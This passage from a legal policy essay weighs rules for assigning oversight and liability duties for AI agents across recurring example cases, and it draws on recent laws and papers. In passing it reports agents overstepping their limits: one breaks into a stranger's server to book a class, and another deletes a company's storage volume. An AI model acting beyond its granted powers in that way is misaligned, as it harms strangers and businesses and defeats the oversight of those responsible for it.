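The laws and proposals suggest seven ways to assign oversight duties. A rule could give them to people who use an agent professionally, to those who control its goals and permissions, to those who profit from it, or to organisations above a certain size. Duties could grow with the powers someone grants to the agent. Vendors could carry most duties for consumer agents, leaving a few to users. Finally, everyone involved could share responsibility.

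| Rule | Marta and her vendor | Hugo and his employer | Velling and its hotels | Alice and Company Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional purpose | Lets Marta off until summer, though she has the same controls in spring | Covers Hugo, but may miss the employer that could block the agent | Covers the hotels, which cannot test the scoring | Excuses Alice even from stopping the agent and warning people |
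| Control over goals and permissions | Covers Marta from March | Covers both, if it counts control over the mailbox | Covers Velling for the scoring and the hotels for the decision | Too heavy if any control makes Alice a deployer |
| Economic benefit | Covers Marta only once she profits | Covers the employer, which may not know about the agent, and may miss Hugo | Puts more on Velling than on the model developer | Covers Y and lets Alice off |
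| Size | Lets Marta off | Depends on the employer's payroll | Lets Velling off, despite its 30,000 applicants | Lets Alice off, and Y too if it is small |
| Power granted | Gives Marta light duties from March | Applies when Hugo connects the mailbox, but includes duties he cannot perform alone | Heavy, because the agent affects people's jobs | Light for Alice, but misses a power she never granted |
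| Vendor first, light user duties | Fits the limit and log, but only Marta can check the chair | The vendor may not know whose mailbox it is | Fits Velling, if the model developer helps | Fits best |
| Shared responsibility | Nobody in particular has to read the log | Each can wait for the other to act | Fits, if each task has an owner | Helps the strangers get paid, but may prevent nothing |

### Purpose, profit and size

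Professional purpose is a defensible rough proxy for things like how many strangers someone deals with and whether they can absorb the cost of compliance. It becomes less reliable when a household can use an agent to send hundreds of messages in an evening. As in Marta's case, it suits duties that come with running a business better than a duty to stop an agent that has gone wrong, which a parent can do as easily as a shopkeeper.

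Profit is a better guide to who should pay for harm than to who should prevent it. IMDA suggests that when everyone took care and an agent still did something unforeseeable, the law might consider whether the parties who bear the risk also receive the benefits. That would favour making Company Y, which earns money from every subscriber, bear the loss before the strangers whose documents leaked. But earning money from an agent does not give anyone access to its log, and Hugo, who gains little except an empty inbox, is the only person who can see what his agent is doing.

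Two American laws, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, already place their heavier duties on large developers. Gardhouse and colleagues note that this avoids the difficulty of classifying each system by its intended use, but may miss highly capable agents that smaller companies develop or deploy. A size threshold is reasonable for duties that need a research department, but it works badly for oversight of agents, especially if it counts employees, because agents let three people do work that once took thirty. The number of people an agent affects would be a fairer measure.

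### Control that someone has, or could have had

Control fits the purpose of oversight much better, but the law has to define it carefully. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* draws on earlier work arguing that a party must have knowledge and control at the same time before the law can sensibly hold it accountable. A single party in an AI supply chain rarely has both. The paper would therefore keep the main responsibility with the regulated business, but give its suppliers duties based on their contribution to the risk and on what they knew, controlled and could have prevented. The call to regulate suppliers does not serve the obvious interest of Microsoft, which funded the research.

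The same paper describes a perverse incentive to monitor very little, because a company that does so can plausibly say it knew nothing, while thorough monitoring produces evidence against it. If duties depended only on the control a party actually has, a vendor could avoid them by leaving out the log and the stop button. Duties should instead depend on the control each party could have had at a reasonable cost. This test is close to Calabresi's and would cover Hugo's employer as well as the vendor.

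A simpler rule would treat the agent like an employee. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, because otherwise companies would have a reason to replace accountable staff with software and avoid responsibility for its mistakes. This is persuasive for Air Canada or the boiler company, but much less so for Alice, because an employer can train, test and dismiss its staff, while she can only stop using a product that somebody else designed. Schneier seems to expect more of suppliers in such cases. He asks whether Visa will take responsibility when its shopping agent buys something the customer does not want, and why anyone would trust the system if Visa won't.

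### Duties that grow with the agent's powers

Control is easier to apply if the law looks at each power separately. Someone may control how much an agent spends but have no idea which files it opens. The duties could then be roughly these:

| Power | What the vendor should supply | What the person granting it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Spend money | A default limit, and confirmation of purchases above it | Choose a suitable limit and look at the monthly statement |
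| Write to strangers | A notice that an agent is writing, and a record of the messages | Answer complaints and correct false statements |
| Open other people's data | Access to selected files, and a list of those the agent opened | Get permission from whoever is responsible for the data |
| Change other people's systems | Approval for irreversible steps, and a delay before deletions where possible | Grant the narrowest access and keep a separate backup |

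Under this rule, Marta would have duties from the day she connected the card, not from when her occasional selling became a business. The duties would grow if she raised the limit. She would also be more likely to know about them, because the vendor could explain each one on the screen where she grants the power.

The rule has two weaknesses. First, a permission can be broader than it looks. An agent with access to somebody's email can often reset the passwords to their other accounts, so the law should treat access to a mailbox as a large grant of power even if the user only wanted help with newsletters. Second, an agent may take a power that nobody gave it. Alice granted access to one document and a card with a payment limit, and no duty attached to those permissions would have made her responsible for preventing a break-in. Only the companies that built and tested the agent could have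 prevented one.

### Vendors first

That leads to the proposal to give vendors most of the duties for consumer agents. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the maker of an agent as responsible for protecting the user from harm and for resolving any problems that involve third parties. The user keeps final responsibility for having chosen to use the service. This is a sensible description of who made which decision, but it leaves users' duties undefined.

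*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a system of certified agents in which responsibility falls on the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk. The agent's provider would be responsible for actions outside the user's authorisation, for missing logs, and for ignoring the user's decision to withdraw permission. The platform where the agent acts would be responsible for poor login security and for refusing certified agents without good reason. The account holder would be responsible for fraudulent instructions, for unlawful misuse, and for knowingly overriding warnings that the rules require.

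Under this scheme Company Y would be responsible for the break-in, and Amazon would have to give Perplexity a recorded reason for any refusal. But the account holder would be responsible mainly for deliberate wrongdoing. Someone who means no harm could connect an agent to a mailbox full of strangers' medical notes, never look at it again, and have no responsibility.

A short list of user duties would close most of that gap. Users should leave the protections on or accept the consequences of turning them off. After an incident, they should follow the steps that Singapore's authorities advise, such as stopping the agent and warning the people affected. None of this requires technical skill or constant attention.

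Vendors can also help when someone uses an agent at work. Hugo's vendor could detect that he was connecting a company email address and first ask the company's administrator for approval. Hugo's employer could then decide whether to allow the agent before it read any customer's file, and the vendor would have to build the check only once.

### Many hands

Dividing tasks among several parties creates a risk that Gardhouse and colleagues call the "many-hands problem". Several companies and people shape what an agent does, so responsibility, control and knowledge are split among them, and nobody has a complete view of the risk or full responsibility for it. In their account, the AI Act acknowledges this by giving each role its own duties, but assumes that companies further down the chain can manage the risk with the information that suppliers give them.

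Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this information will be detailed or prompt enough. They argue that a company with formal duties also needs the technical means to monitor the agent and override its actions. The problem grows when agents from different companies deal with each other, because no single company can see the whole exchange. As a starting point, they suggest that the EU's AI Office, or another central body, pool the information companies must already report under the Act.

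This is a strong argument against duties that consist mostly of passing documents along, but a weaker one against dividing responsibility, since somebody has to provide each safeguard. A better conclusion is that every task needs an owner who can perform it. In the PocketOS case, Railway should have been responsible for delaying deletions, PocketOS for keeping a separate backup, and Cursor's maker for the approval prompt. A law that assigns responsibility by task could therefore cover hosts and tool suppliers too.

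*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) scores each party's responsibility for each harmful event from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, using records of how the agent came to act. The final result depends on weights that somebody has to choose, and a court would find it hard to explain to Alice why her share was 0.07. The more useful idea is that a person can have a large share on one dimension and almost none on another.

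Regulators can also strengthen a small buyer's position in the chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes how the UK's financial regulator required firms to obtain promises from their IT suppliers, such as access for auditors and notice of important changes. Suppliers responded by offering standard terms for financial firms. Velling could never negotiate such terms with a model developer on its own. If every firm that sells a recruitment agent had to obtain them, the developer would have a reason to offer standard terms to all of them.

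### More duties on model developers

Others think the law should reach further up the chain. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2 December 2026), Rossini identified gaps in liability for agents, especially for model developers. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would close some of them by adapting American negligence law. Under this proposal, courts would widen the duty of care so that people could claim for economic or emotional injury when a model does something closely comparable to serious human wrongdoing. Courts would also borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability, which lets a claimant rely on how a product failed instead of identifying the exact defect.

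Both changes would help Z and the strangers in Alice's case. Their losses were mostly financial, and they could not have shown which part of the model's training went wrong. But a burglar who did what the model did would clearly have acted wrongfully.

The economic argument supports the same conclusion. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor whose work Jotwell reviews, favours product liability for AI partly because it applies the "cheapest cost avoider" principle and partly because it pushes companies to produce safety information. A model developer can train thousands of agents at once to ask before acting, and it usually has the money to pay a claim.

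One objection to placing duties on model developers is that they know little about where their models are used. The objection is strong when the harm depends on the setting. Deleting a storage volume is routine in one company and a disaster in another, so Anthropic could not have known from the command alone what it would do to PocketOS. But breaking into a stranger's server to book an exercise class is wrong in any setting, and a developer can train its model not to do it without knowing anything about the customer. Model developers should therefore have the heaviest duties for conduct that is unacceptable everywhere. For other conduct, they should test their models, warn about known failures and give notice of changes.

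American courts consider whether an activity is uncommon when deciding whether it deserves strict liability, which may weaken the case for such duties as agents spread. In later work, Shavell calls this requirement a serious policy mistake because it keeps every common dangerous activity outside strict liability. If he is right, the companies behind agents should not be excused just because millions of people will soon use them.

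### Privacy, small firms and agents without a vendor

The first objection to these rules is privacy, because a vendor that has to look for problems may end up reading people's messages and seeing their purchases and medical appointments. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on a national identity system for agents in China, accepts that it should be hard to attribute an agent to the wrong person, but also argues that people who run agents have a legitimate interest in not being continuously identifiable to every platform and counterparty.

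This is a good reason to prefer limits over monitoring. A spending cap works without anybody looking at what the user buys, and a log can stay on the user's device until there is a complaint. An agent that asks a shop about prices could carry a reference number that only its vendor can connect to a name, but an agent that negotiates a contract will usually have to say whom it represents. People should also remain free to take risks with their own money, which is why the limit in the example is a default that they can raise. That freedom is a much weaker argument when the agent handles somebody else's data.

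Small vendors have a fair complaint about fixed costs. If a safeguard pays for itself only once a vendor has 15,500 users, a rule that requires every vendor to build its own will favour large companies. It could also leave most agents dependent on a few suppliers, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* warns that such concentration creates a single point of failure. Regulators can reduce the cost by specifying the result and letting small vendors buy the limit from a card company or cloud host. They shouldn't exempt small vendors from having a limit, because a user can lose as much through a small vendor's agent as through a large one's.

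Open-source agents are a harder case, because when someone installs OpenClaw at home, there may be no company that sold it. If volunteers had to test and monitor every copy, many would probably stop publishing. It is more reasonable to expect a published agent to come with cautious default settings, and to treat whoever changes a setting as the vendor for that setting. A hobbyist who gives the agent unrestricted access to a server would then be responsible for that choice. Card companies, mail services and hosts can still apply their own limits. But someone with no savings who runs both the agent and the model at home could harm strangers, with no company able to prevent the harm or pay for it. Compulsory insurance is hard to enforce against people who can install software without anyone's permission, so part of this risk would remain.

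Singapore's working group worried about moral hazard, since users who never pay for losses have less reason to be careful. Having users bear a small fixed share of the loss would keep some of that incentive, much as American credit card holders can be liable for the first $50 of unauthorised charges. Users who turn off a protection after a clear warning could bear more. Liability for deliberate misuse should stay entirely with the user. The LessWrong post argues that people can refrain from malice with almost no effort, while a vendor would have to defeat an intelligent opponent who can adapt to each new safeguard.

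### A user for one duty and a deployer for another

Two of the seven rules work best, particularly when combined. Vendors of consumer agents should have to test and limit the agents and record what they do, and anyone who grants an agent power over other people's money, data or systems should take on duties that grow with that power. Both rules assign duties based on control. Professional purpose is still useful for setting the duties owed to customers and employees, profit for deciding who should pay, and size for deciding how much paperwork a company must produce.

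This conclusion assumes that vendors can build limits that agents cannot get around, and that they have the money or insurance to pay when the limits fail. It also assumes that most harm from private use comes from the way agents behave, not from reckless instructions. Nobody has measured this, and if reckless instructions cause most of the harm, users should have heavier duties. Evidence that people approve dangerous commands when an agent asks supports relying less on their vigilance, but most of that evidence comes from programmers.

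A law built this way would not need to decide whether somebody is a user or a deployer in general. The AI Act already moves slightly in this direction by requiring deployers to keep only the logs they control. Data protection law is similar. Hugo would be responsible for a customer list he copied for his own business, but probably not for the emails he answers for his employer. The drawback is that people would have to keep track of several duties instead of one label. Vendors could make that manageable by showing each duty when a person grants the corresponding power.

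In July, Marta would have a deployer's duties towards the people who buy her chairs. She would have to describe the chairs truthfully, answer complaints and label invented photographs. She would still be a user when it came to testing the agent, and her only spending duties would be to choose a limit and check her statement, as in March. Hugo would have to ask before connecting the mailbox and report a misdirected file, while his employer would be responsible for access to the mailbox and for the customers' data. Velling would test its scoring, the hotels would make a real decision about each applicant, and the model developer would warn Velling before changing the model.

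Alice would be a user for almost everything, including the class at midnight. If she also volunteered as secretary of a parents' association and connected its mailbox, which contains notes on children's allergies, she would need the association's permission and would have to limit what the agent could open. She would have a deployer's duties for that mailbox only, even though nobody paid her.
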